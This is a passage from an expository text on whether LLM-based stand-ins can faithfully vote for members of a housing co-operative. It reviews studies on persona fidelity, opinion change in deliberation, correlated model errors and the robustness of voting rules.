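Swap tests have produced very different results. Ahn and colleagues reassigned the mega-study twins' predictions to other participants 10,000 times. The predictions had explained 4.44% of the differences between people, but after reassignment they explained at most 0.036%, so the twins did use their own person's record, though weakly. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a simulated person's whole demographic identity changed the answers by less than 2% of their error. Since some systems exaggerate demographic facts and others almost ignore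 them, a co-operative has to test the one it plans to use.

In the **removal test**, the board asks the same question first with no information about the member, then with only his age and income, and finally with the full record. The stand-in votes no each time. The default view and the stereotype give the same answer on this question, so removal can't distinguish them, though the swap could. The test is more useful on a set of questions where the member is known to disagree with the default view. If the full record rarely changes the answers to those questions, the record adds little. In the mega-study, the empty persona explained 0.10% of the differences between people, demographics explained 2.19%, and the full record explained 4.44%.

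The board can test a stand-in by reversing the proposal. It asks whether the co-operative should adopt the 8% rise, then whether it should reject it, and the two answers should be opposite. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) describes three versions of this test. One changes a single word or phrase so that the answer ought to flip, another swaps the positions of the two options, and a third does both. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a neutral version that names both options, which helps to show whether a model agrees with whatever it reads.

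Such faults are common enough to make the check worthwhile. The models tested in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) produced claims that agreed with the question on half of the survey questions, whatever the person's profile. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time. The stand-in for flat 62 passes this check because it opposes the rise under every wording. It is consistently wrong, which only a comparison with his real opinion could show. People's answers can also change with the wording, so a failed reversal is the clearest evidence against a stand-in when the person it represents answers both versions consistently.

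**A stand-in can be tested on questions where its member is unusual.** The board works out the usual answer to each held-out question among members of similar age and income. It then scores the stand-in separately on questions where its member gives that answer and questions where he doesn't. Suppose the member in flat 62 gives the usual answer to 15 out of 20 questions, and his stand-in is right about 14 of these but only one of the other five. Its overall accuracy is 75%, slightly better than the best unmodified model in the study by Park and colleagues, but it is usually wrong when he differs from his group. Five questions are too few to judge one stand-in, so the board should combine the results of many members.

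*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found the same weakness on a smaller scale. Models were 9.7% less steerable towards people whose opinions didn't fit their demographic group. Those models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Some weeks later, the board asks the member the same questions again, without reminding him of his earlier answers. If he still supports the rise, a change of mind can't explain the stand-in's vote. If he now opposes it, the board should ask what has changed. A new reason, such as a cut in his pension, suggests that the record needs updating. If he has no new reason, he may be undecided, and a third interview would help show whether his answer keeps changing.

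Twin-2K-500 contains repeated answers of this kind, given about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average answer was stable and the rest was noise. The twins explained 5.3% of the variation, less than a tenth of what was stable, so people's inconsistency doesn't account for most of the twins' errors. The twins did much better on public policy questions, capturing about a quarter of the stable differences specific to each question. That is more encouraging for a vote on rent, though most of those differences remain unexplained.

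For the member in flat 62, the checks point to his age and income. The board could delete both from his record and test the stand-in again. It should repeat all the questions, because the same details may have helped the stand-in answer some of the others correctly.

### Why these errors can go unnoticed

Asking a member whether she agrees with what her stand-in wrote may not show how well it would answer new questions for her. In Fell's study, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell compared the agents' answers to new questions with the participants' own, some agents agreed with their person every time and others almost never. The participants hadn't seen this comparison. The answers they saw during the interview either matched their own or came with a chance to correct the agent, so most of them left having seen it succeed.

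A fluent statement is also easy to accept. Fell suggests that this may be the Barnum effect, the tendency to find a general description surprisingly personal, as people do with horoscopes. Some participants thought the agent's answer was better than their own, and a few changed their minds to match it. Such a change can improve someone's thinking, but it makes approval poor evidence that the agent predicted correctly. In one case, a participant opposed a proposal because a sick child might be unable to keep warm. The agent supported it but asked for "strong transparency and safeguards". A person could recognise her concern in that sentence and overlook that the agent voted the opposite way. She is less likely to miss this if she records her own vote before seeing the agent's.

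The study had 12 participants and used unfamiliar subjects, so some participants may not have had firm opinions for their agents to match. But approval was high even where the agents' answers differed from the participants' own, and nobody could see that the agents were more alike than the participants were. A member who sees only her own stand-in can't notice that a hundred other stand-ins use the same arguments.

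Her neighbours may not notice either. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each exchanged messages with both the researcher and the system, and 13 correctly identified the researcher, which is not clearly better than guessing. The sample was small, and the conversations were about imaginary emergencies, such as a baby elephant on a skyscraper, so they tested style and personality more than opinions. The paper also cites a study in which acquaintances detected imitations that strangers found much more convincing. Even if a message sounds like her, the neighbours can't tell whether the vote reflects her view unless they know how she feels about the rent.

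The board's statistics can hide the same errors. Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the average answer for everyone scored 76.9 out of 100 on the mega-study's questions, while the twins scored 75.8. As with the imaginary program that said yes for everyone, such a score shows little about how accurate the predictions are for atypical people. The twins in that study were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

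Suppose stand-ins are right 80% of the time for the 90 members of the co-operative whose views are usual for their group, but only 20% of the time for the 11 whose views are unusual. Average accuracy is 73%, which looks respectable. But on yes-or-no motions, the stand-ins for those 11 members would vote against their views four times out of five, which is worse than a coin toss.

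## Does a stand-in change its mind when the person would?

A stand-in could match a member's opinion when a meeting opens and still misrepresent her by the end. The member in flat 14 wants a 4% rise, but she would accept 8% with a hardship fund if she knew what the surveyor had found. Her stand-in should keep to 4% if a neighbour just repeats that 8% is sensible. It should accept 8% once the surveyor explains that patches would fail within three years, but only if someone offers the fund. A test on held-out questions doesn't measure this, because it records only one answer at one time.

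If a stand-in never changes its position, the discussion is pointless for the person it represents. Burke objected to binding instructions for elected representatives for the same reason. If the stand-in changes its position too easily, the person's vote depends on who spoke last. To tell whether a stand-in changes its position too little or too much, a developer needs to know how much real people change theirs.

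### How much people change

Much of the evidence comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s to find out what a representative group would think after receiving balanced information and discussing it. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* cites Fishkin's figures for nine national polls, in which attitudes changed on 72% of 58 policy measures. According to research summarised in *DeliberationBench* (2026), participants also learn facts, and people from opposing political camps can move closer together on complex policies. This is less likely on issues that mainly symbolise identity.

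In some polls, the totals hardly change. In the 2017 Korean poll on two nuclear reactors, 57.0% of those who took a side initially wanted to resume construction. Jang and colleagues report that this share rose to 59.3% after participants had studied the issue and was 59.2% after three days of deliberation. A stand-in has to follow one person, so it matters whether few people changed sides or many did in opposite directions. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the organisers published individual answers only from the first survey. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studies how deliberation changes people's positions relative to one another, and argues that many mathematical models of opinion change fail to explain these shifts.

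Short discussions seem to move people only a little. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recorded 697 online groups of four Americans, who each chatted with the other three in turn about a claim such as "Euthanasia can be justified." In the groups set aside for testing, the spread of private opinions (the standard deviation on a six-point scale) fell by only about 0.10. The researchers also fitted a classic formula, the DeGroot model, to people's answers:

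*x*′ = α*x* + (1 − α)*y*

Here *x* is a person's opinion before a conversation, *x*′ is their opinion afterwards, and *y* is their partner's opinion. The best fit for private opinions was α = 0.92, which implies that a partner who disagrees by two points shifts the person's opinion by about 0.15 points.

Talking seems to have an effect beyond that of reading. *Does talking matter?* compared members of an Irish citizens' assembly with people who received the same information but did not deliberate, and found that deliberation had a separate effect. Testing a stand-in only on how it responds to briefing papers would miss this effect.

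### A replay of 100 discussions

Shao compared people and agents in an unusually controlled way, using a logic puzzle called the Wason card task. Suppose four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, you need to turn over E and 7, because only those two could break it. Only 11% of participants had the right answer before their group discussed the puzzle.

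For each of 100 recorded groups, Shao created one agent per participant and gave it that participant's starting answer, the cards and the rule. The agents did not see the right answer or one another's starting answers. In the main version, Shao told them to defend their starting answer and reminded them of it at every turn, though they could still change it. They could also stay silent. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in either an ordinary chat mode or a reasoning mode. The same code scored people and agents.

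Even so, the human and agent scores were not fully comparable. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the dataset keeps their last recorded answer, which may be out of date. With those answers included, 24.0% of human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 57.0% when only people who posted are counted. Because agents almost always posted, Shao relies most on the 45 groups in which every person posted too.

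| | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement, 45 groups where everyone spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| Full agreement, all 100 groups | 24.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Whole group agreed on the right answer | 11.0% | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| Whole group agreed on a wrong answer | 13.0% | 32.0% | 12.0% |
| Reworded puzzle: agreed on the right answer | – | 36.7% | 24.7% |
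| Reworded puzzle: agreed on a wrong answer | – | 43.3% | 74.0% |
| Agents that kept their starting answer | – | 34.6% | 17.1% |

The simulation normally stopped once the agents had agreed, which could have cut off later disagreement. When Shao ran every discussion to its full length, the agents still agreed in 87.0% of groups in chat mode and 100% in reasoning mode.

The models might also have recognised the puzzle, which is famous, so Shao replaced its letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" and kept the logic the same. Agents agreed almost as often as before, but mostly on wrong answers. The new rule is less natural than the old one, which may have made the puzzle harder. Even so, the result shows that agreement among agents is a poor sign that they are right.

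Another test hid the agents' messages from one another, so each worked on the original puzzle alone. Full agreement in chat mode fell to 31.0%, which suggests that those agents had been persuading one another or conforming. In reasoning mode it was still 91.0%, and every group that agreed had the right answer. The reasoning-mode agents had largely dropped their participants' answers and solved the puzzle themselves. That would be useful in an adviser, but a stand-in is supposed to represent its participant, who might have stayed wrong.

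The study is limited to one puzzle, which has a right answer, unlike a decision about a rent rise. Besides the DeepSeek model, Shao tested only Qwen3-14B, whose agents fully agreed in 65.7% of the 100 groups. Shao chose the comparison with the 45 groups after seeing the results, and those groups were smaller than average, but the planned comparison of all 100 groups shows an even larger gap. Another comparison, based on the answers people submitted, shows nearly the same gap as the 45 groups.

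The supplement reports a small test on a question of opinion, in which the agents converged less than the people did. Twenty people in a Japanese classroom discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Eight of them had experience of job-hunting, and the distance between their average opinions and those of the other twelve fell from 2.59 to 0.60 over the discussion. Without reminders of their starting opinions, the agents closed about a third as much of the distance as the people did. With reminders, they closed about two-thirds as much, although reminders might be expected to make them change less. With 20 people and one run of each version, these figures could easily be due to chance.

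Chuang and colleagues' much larger study also covered questions of opinion and found too much agreement among the agents. Each agent was given a participant's demographic profile, first opinion and first post. In groups of agents based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.34, more than three times as much as it did among people. One participant distrusted the mainstream news both before and after the discussion, but the agent standing in for them said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale. Too much agreement is therefore the better-supported finding, but a developer can't assume that every stand-in will err that way.

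### Drift towards the model's own position

When agents converge, they often do so near the model's default view. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) set up debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a neutral agent with no assigned party, whose answers showed the model's own leaning. They repeatedly asked the agents to rate their views from 0 to 10. If the model leaned to one side, the agent on the other side gave up much of its position. If the model had no clear leaning, the two partisans met in the middle. The drift continued even when the neutral agent did not take part. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that Republican agents moved towards the centre while Democratic and neutral agents stayed roughly where they were.

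Newer models still drift. Jang and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol play every part in their main debates among simulated Korean citizens. On six of seven questions, the debates ended with a similar split whether the agents had all started on one side, all on the other or evenly divided. The final majority took the side that most of the simulated citizens had chosen in an earlier survey.

The researchers then repeated the debates as monologues, in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models they tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as in the debates, so most of the change happened without any persuasion. A reader of the debate transcripts would probably conclude that the agents had persuaded each other, because they answered one another's arguments and often changed sides.

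Agents can also drop facts that ought to change a vote. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, divided the facts of ethical dilemmas and news stories among agents with opposing positions. After three rounds of discussion, up to 72% of the most important facts no longer appeared in any GPT-4.1 agent's message. For Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, the loss was between 22% and 38%. A fact can influence an agent that doesn't repeat it, so these figures may overstate the harm. But if the surveyor's warning dropped out of the stand-ins' discussion, flat 14's stand-in would lose its best reason to change its vote.

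### Simulated and real changes compared

The most direct test is to give a person and a model the same arguments and compare how their answers change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 391 people in the United Kingdom. Participants gave their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, received each person's starting opinion and profile and predicted the second answer.

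On a five-point scale, the models' average error was between 0.64 and 0.90 points, and five of the six showed no consistent lean in either direction. When the models had to guess the starting opinion as well, all six failed. They also changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They did no better than chance at identifying which comments the person had found most convincing.

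That last result is the most worrying for a stand-in. A program that repeated everybody's starting opinion might also have a low average error, because people often keep their opinions. A developer should therefore check separately whether the model can predict who will change their mind and which argument will persuade them. Other studies suggest that models are weak at this. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether arguments would change their minds, and their answers agreed only slightly with those of real people. Some models were too resistant and others too receptive. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), which simulated 341 participants, found the models too easily swayed by other people's opinions.

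Models' answers can even shift in the opposite direction from people's. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters read balanced briefings and deliberated. Participants' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers gave the same briefings to models playing people with the same demographic profiles. Hostility fell by 1.04 to 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, hardly changed for DeepSeek V3 and rose by 0.50 for GPT-5.1.

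Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with articles on topics such as pasta and chess. Hostility still fell by 0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, so a change after the real briefings doesn't show that their arguments caused it. The comparison with people is imperfect because the real participants also talked to one another, and the models had only demographic profiles to work from. These models are older than five of the six that Jang and colleagues used.

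Newer models also did badly when Jang and colleagues simulated the Korean reactor poll. Agents built from real respondents' records read short summaries of both sides and then debated. In five of the six models, support for resuming construction fell after the summaries, but it rose slightly among real participants. After the debates, support was between 31% and 49%, depending on the model, compared with 59.2% in the real panel. The records held only age, sex, province, occupation and party, and the debates were much less extensive than the three-day event, so better records and a fuller discussion might have improved the match.

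In another experiment, researchers gave each of these agents an argument against its current position and varied the argument's stated source. When they labelled it as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% of agents changed sides. Fewer changed when the label named another participant than when there was no label. In a real meeting, a stand-in that behaves this way could ignore a good point from another participant but follow a mistaken note in its own memory.

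### What agreement among stand-ins is worth

Suppose five members send stand-ins to a committee, and after some discussion all five support the 8% rise. Shao's figures suggest that the board would learn very little from this about whether the members themselves would have agreed. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, people fully agreed 51.1% of the time and agents in reasoning mode 95.6% of the time. Even if the agents had agreed in every case where the people did, the people would have agreed in only 53% of the cases where the agents did (51.1 divided by 95.6). A board that ignored the agents would put the chance at 51%. The 53% is an upper limit, as is the equivalent 60% for chat mode, and neither requires people and agents to have agreed on the same answer.

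Agreement among five people is stronger evidence than agreement among five stand-ins built on one model, because people bring different experience and can refuse to give way. The stand-ins share a default view and may reach the same position without any exchange between them.

### Telling a stand-in to hold its ground

Firmer instructions have some effect on whether stand-ins keep their positions. Without any instruction to defend their starting answers, Shao's agents agreed in 98.7% of groups in chat mode and 100% in reasoning mode. With the instruction, they still agreed in 81.7% and 96.0%. Adding a reminder at every turn did not lower agreement further. Jang and colleagues got a larger effect by adding a single line that restated an agent's position. This sharply reduced how often agents switched sides in all six models, even when the researchers had assigned the position.

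But an instruction of this kind only controls how many stand-ins change sides, and the co-operative also needs the right ones to change. Suppose the surveyor's report would persuade 20 of the 101 members. A developer adjusts the instruction until exactly 20 stand-ins change their votes, but which ones change is random. On average, only about four of them will represent members who would have changed theirs. The number of changed votes is right, but about 32 stand-ins vote wrongly: 16 that should have changed and 16 that shouldn't have. If no stand-in had changed its vote, only 20 would be wrong.

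Training on real discussions is more promising. After Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on what participants had written, the agents converged much less and made smaller errors about how individuals' private opinions changed. On topics outside the training data, however, the agents' private opinions still converged more than people's did, slightly for one model and by a wide margin for the other two. A new motion about a roof would also be outside the training data.

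The co-operative could also ask the member in flat 14 beforehand what would change her mind. She might say she would pay 8% if a cheaper repair wouldn't last and her poorer neighbours had some protection. Her stand-in could then check whether those conditions held, instead of estimating how persuasive she would find the surveyor. The board would still need to test how well such conditions predict her votes, and she can't foresee every argument. If an unexpected one comes up and she can't reply in time, the stand-in can report her last known view and note that she hasn't heard the argument.

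## What do wrong or manipulated stand-ins do to the group's decision?

Suppose the co-operative holds a yes-or-no vote on an 8% rise with a hardship fund, and all 101 members leave the vote to their stand-ins. If the members cast their own votes, the motion would pass 56 to 45. Whether it still passes depends partly on how many stand-ins are wrong, but more on whether their errors favour one side.

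### Errors that favour neither side

Suppose each stand-in has an 80% chance of voting as its member would, and their mistakes are independent. On average, 44.8 of the 56 yes voters' stand-ins vote yes correctly, and 9 of the 45 no voters' stand-ins vote yes by mistake. The expected total is 53.8 yes votes, so the motion should still pass. But its expected lead has fallen from 11 votes to 6.6, and the yes total has a standard deviation of about four votes, so the motion falls short of the required 51 about 21% of the time.

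The same calculation works for any group:

expected yes share = (2*a* − 1)*s* + 1 − *a*

Here *s* is the true share of yes voters and *a* is the accuracy of the stand-ins. If *a* is 1, the expected share is the true share. If *a* is one half, the expected share is 50% whatever the members think. Between those values, errors shrink the expected lead but don't reverse it. Chance also matters less as a group grows, so a large group with a clear majority almost always gets the right result. With 1,010 members who split in the same proportions, the risk of a wrong result falls from 21% to about 0.5%.

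A larger group makes the result more reliable only if the majority's lead grows with the group. If the 101 members split 51 to 50, their stand-ins would reverse the result about 47% of the time, and a one-vote lead would be no safer in a larger group.

### Errors that favour one side

Now suppose the stand-ins misread 32% of the yes voters but only 5% of the no voters. They get about 18 of the 56 yes voters and 2 of the 45 no voters wrong, so they are still right 80% of the time. But the expected number of yes votes is now 40.3, and the true majority loses over 99% of the time.

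| Members | True split | Majority loses, errors favour neither side | Majority loses, errors favour no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 56 to 45 | 21% | over 99% |
| 1,010 | 560 to 450 | about 0.5% | almost always |
| 10,100 | 5,600 to 4,500 | almost never | almost always |

Adding members only makes the wrong result more certain. If *e*<sub>yes</sub> and *e*<sub>no</sub> are the shares of yes and no voters whom the stand-ins misread, the expected yes share is (1 − *e*<sub>yes</sub>)*s* + *e*<sub>no</sub>(1 − *s*). With the rates above, it exceeds one half only when more than 71% of members support the motion. The board would in effect require 73 votes instead of 51, without anyone having decided on that rule.

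If the board knew both error rates, it could work backwards from the 40.3 votes to the true support of about 55%. But it could measure the rates only on earlier motions, and they may differ on this one. The corrected figure would also be an estimate of opinion, like a poll, because the board still couldn't tell which 18 or so yes voters had stand-ins that voted wrongly.

### Why stand-ins built on one model make the same mistakes

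When all the stand-ins use the same model, their errors are likely to favour one side because they share its default views and stereotypes. For example, if the model's default view is against higher rents, it will tend to interpret unclear records as opposition to an increase.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) measured such errors in three American presidential elections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B voted on behalf of survey respondents, using each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For the 5,141 respondents in 2020, Claude chose the same candidate as the respondent 85% of the time and put the Democratic share within about 3 points of the true figure. But it put men's support for the Democrat 10.6 points too low and women's 3.5 points too high. In all three elections, it made the gap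 between men and women about three times as large as it really was.

These errors partly cancelled out in the national total, but they might not in a smaller group with a different make-up. If nearly all the members of a co-operative were men, an error of 10.6 points would turn a 55% majority into a minority.

Asking the model again doesn't help. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people, so a majority vote among the runs preserved its mistakes. Removing gender from the profiles cut Claude's largest error for either sex by 42% and hardly changed its accuracy. But removing race made its estimate of Black voters' support for the Democrat 18.5 points too low, when it had been within 1 point of the truth.

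Using several models helps less than one might hope. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. When one model answered the same items several times, the typical correlation between its errors was close to 1. Between open models from different families, it was still about 0.6. They also give a formula for how often a majority vote is wrong when the number of voters grows without limit:

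error = Φ( −Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) / √ρ )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *p* is the accuracy of one voter, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to determine the votes. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority's error approaches zero as the group grows. With a correlation of 0.6, it never falls below about 14%, compared with 20% for a single voter.

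Even a weak correlation makes a large group's decision much less reliable. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the effective number of independent voters as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between the votes themselves. At a correlation of 0.1, 101 voters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of voters would be equivalent to more than ten. The related formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that the share of correct votes would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, however many voters took part.

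Models from different companies may share errors because they learn from much the same internet text and their developers tune them in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests both reasons for the correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 it found between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Better models may not solve the problem. In one set of multiple-choice tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and the more accurate models shared more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable.

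Those tests had one right answer for every voter, whereas the right answer for a stand-in depends on its member. Shared errors change a vote only when they push in the same direction, but that direction could differ from one motion to the next. Stand-ins might misread yes voters as no voters on rent and do the reverse on repairs. If the board averaged its tests over all motions, it would find no bias, so it needs to check each kind of motion separately.

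### Filling in for people who stay away

In practice, many members would vote in person. Suppose 81 attend the meeting and 20 send stand-ins, and the members' true preferences still split 56 to 45. The value of the stand-ins then depends on whether the absent members think like those who attend.

| | Absent members think like the others | Absent members mostly support the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the meeting | 45 yes, 36 no | 39 yes, 42 no |
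| Absent members | 11 yes, 9 no | 17 yes, 3 no |
| Result without the absent members | passes | fails |
| Chance of passing, errors favour neither side | 99.8% | 93% |
| Chance of passing, errors favour no | 93% | 55% |

If the absent members think like those present, the meeting gets the right result by itself and stand-ins only add risk. If they think differently, the meeting gets the wrong result without stand-ins, and even fairly poor ones improve the chance of a correct result.

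In a study published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026, Majumdar and colleagues found something similar in Aarau's 2023 budget vote. They used surveys to identify voters who were likely to abstain because they had few digital skills, little interest in politics or little trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, replaced some or all of them with ballots from a language model, and compared the winning projects with those from the full vote. They repeated this with randomly chosen voters.

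Stand-ins were more useful for likely abstainers than for random voters. Of 252 voters, 126 were considered likely to abstain because they had low political engagement. Under the equal shares rule, replacing up to 94 of them with stand-ins recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the full vote than replacing random voters did. Stand-ins for likely abstainers mainly brought back projects that had lost because their supporters were missing, while stand-ins for random voters mainly removed projects that had won by chance.

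The two proportional rules, equal shares and Phragmén's, recovered on average 7.5% more than the rule that funds the most popular projects, or 6.7% more when the number of winners was the same. Part of this advantage has little to do with AI, because under equal shares a cheap project needs few supporters and tends to win whoever votes. Even when 80% of voters stayed away and no stand-ins replaced them, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. The co-operative can't expect the same protection when it votes on a single rent motion, because there are no cheap projects that would win despite the errors.

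The form of the ballot affected the stand-ins too. Majumdar and colleagues compared the preferences people and four language models expressed when they picked one project, approved several or distributed points. People's preferences matched across these formats 97% of the time, but the models' matched only 71% to 76% of the time. Whoever designs the ballot could therefore change the stand-ins' votes without altering any member's record. Most of these models are old, and the main tests with abstainers used GPT-3.5, so a co-operative would have to repeat the comparison with its own system.

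### When predictions improve on a sample

A board that only wants a rough idea of members' views before it drafts a motion could ask some of them and let a model predict the rest. Gudiño-Rosero tested this with the Brazilian data, which contain 8,719 choices between pairs of policies by 267 volunteers. He fine-tuned each language model on half of the volunteers, then used it to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 77% of the time and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

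The thesis measures the group's overall preferences by each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. It then tests how closely the win rates from a sample follow those from all 267 volunteers. A random 5% of the volunteers, or about 13 people, accounted for around 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. When GPT-3.5 added predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers, this rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that they are effective for samples below about 30%.

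For the co-operative, that would mean predictions could help if only five or ten members had replied, but they would add little once 30 had. A larger random sample has less chance error for the predictions to correct, and predictions can add a bias that real answers from a random sample don't have. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without. Combining the models by majority vote worked no better than using one of them, as one would expect if they shared many errors.

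### Which voting rules tolerate errors?

When there are more than two options, the voting rule can affect how much harm prediction errors do. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* while building the food donation system described in *WeBuildAI*. Each participant made about 100 choices between pairs of recipients, and the resulting models predicted such choices correctly about 90% of the time.

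They describe the errors with the Mallows model, a standard way to add noise to a ranking. Each voter *i* has a true ranking σ\*<sub>i</sub>, and the probability of a predicted ranking σ<sub>i</sub> falls with the number of pairs *d* that it puts in the wrong order:

P(σ<sub>i</sub>) ∝ φ<sup>*d*(σ<sub>i</sub>, σ\*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>

If φ is close to 0, the prediction is almost always perfect, and if φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely. The model puts two neighbouring options in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ). It rarely reverses options that are far apart in the true ranking. Errors are independent across voters.

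Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda rule tolerates this kind of error. If one option's true average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that the predictions reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also prove that a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities lacks this property, including the Schulze method, one of the rules that suit the Habermas Machine. Under these rules, random errors will very probably reverse clear majorities in some sets of rankings, even in a very large group.

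For example, suppose 56 members rank four roofing firms A, B, C, D and 45 rank them B, C, D, A. Firm A beats each of the others by 56 to 45. If φ is 0.25, a stand-in correctly orders two firms that are adjacent in its member's ranking 80% of the time. The first group ranks A and B next to each other, so about 11 of its stand-ins put B above A. The second group ranks them at opposite ends, so only one or two of its stand-ins put A above B. The predicted vote between A and B is about 46 to 55, and A loses its majority roughly nine times out of ten. The errors are random, but they favour B because stand-ins for A's supporters are more likely to swap the two firms.

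The Borda rule gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to fourth place. With the true rankings, B gets 247 points and A gets 168. B is still far ahead with the predicted rankings, so the predictions don't change the winner, but B's win goes against the 56 members who put A first. The theorem only concerns whether errors change the winner, and a group may have good reasons to prefer a rule that is less tolerant of errors. The theorem also assumes that errors are independent. If the model behind every stand-in is biased toward firm C, Borda counts that bias 101 times. With only two options, Borda is the same as a simple majority, so it wouldn't reduce the 21% risk in the vote on the rent.

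### Votes repeated over time

Some groups that vote often want to share the wins among their members. Perpetual voting rules do this by giving more influence over later decisions to members who have often lost. To apply these rules, a group needs to know whether each member liked each result, which is difficult if many members are absent.

Under the Perpetual Consensus rule, everyone gains one unit of voting weight per round, and those who approved the winner split a deduction equal to the total number of voters. If 10 of 20 voters approve the winner, each of those 10 loses 2 units, for a net loss of 1 that round. An absent member gains a unit every round and never loses any, so if she returns after ten rounds, she has far more influence than people who came every time.

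Shah and colleagues simulated such rules with 20 voters, five options and 50 rounds. Each stand-in learned from its person's past approvals how much weight she gave to features such as cost, then approved options for her when she was away. With stand-ins, long losing streaks and unequal influence generally stayed close to their levels when everyone was present. Once members were absent more than half the time, this no longer held because the stand-ins had too few real votes to learn from.

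The simulation was a favourable test because the voters' preferences never changed and followed the same kind of formula that the stand-ins used to learn them. The stand-ins also had no shared default view that biased them in one direction. In a real group, if a stand-in wrongly approved a winner, its member would get a decision she disliked, and the rule would also count her as satisfied and reduce her weight in the next round.

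### Members who mislead their own stand-ins

People can also cause errors deliberately, most simply by giving their own stand-ins a false or incomplete record. Chen and colleagues analyse incomplete records. In their two-person model, the group averages the stand-ins' reports, and each member chooses how much to reveal to her stand-in. She wants a decision close to her own preference and as little effort as possible. The effort rises ever faster as she reveals more, and revealing everything would take infinite effort.

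The main result is that members with conflicting preferences reveal more than members with similar ones. Suppose the default view is a 4% rise. If one member wants 2% and another wants 6%, each has to reveal more when the other does, or the average will move away from what she wants. If they want 6% and 8%, the first can rely on the second to raise the average. If the second reveals almost everything, her stand-in reports nearly 8%. If the first tells her stand-in nothing, it reports the default 4%, and the average is almost the 6% she wanted.

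The stand-ins never bring the decision closer to the two members' combined preferences than direct participation does, though the two may still be better off with stand-ins if attending in person takes a lot of effort. The model covers only two members. With 101, each would have less influence on the average, so one might expect more of them to leave the work to others.

In this model members can withhold information but not lie, though they may be tempted to. Suppose a stand-in gives equal weight to what its member says and to the default of 4%. If a member wants 6% and says so, her stand-in reports 5%. If she says 8%, it reports 6%, which is her real view. If she says 12%, it reports 8%, and if the other member's stand-in reports 4%, the average is the 6% she wanted. The first lie corrects the stand-in's error and the second takes influence from the other member, but nobody could tell which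 was which from the record alone.

The choice of voting rule can remove much of the temptation to lie. If five members want 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 8%, the median is 4%, and it stays there even if the member who wants 6% claims to want 12%. In a yes-or-no majority vote, nobody gains by telling a stand-in the opposite of what she wants. Borda is more vulnerable, as the committee's vote on three roofing firms showed, so it is a poor choice for members who are likely to game it, even though it copes well with random errors. The board could also close the records before it announces the options, since it is harder to tailor a lie to a motion you haven't seen.

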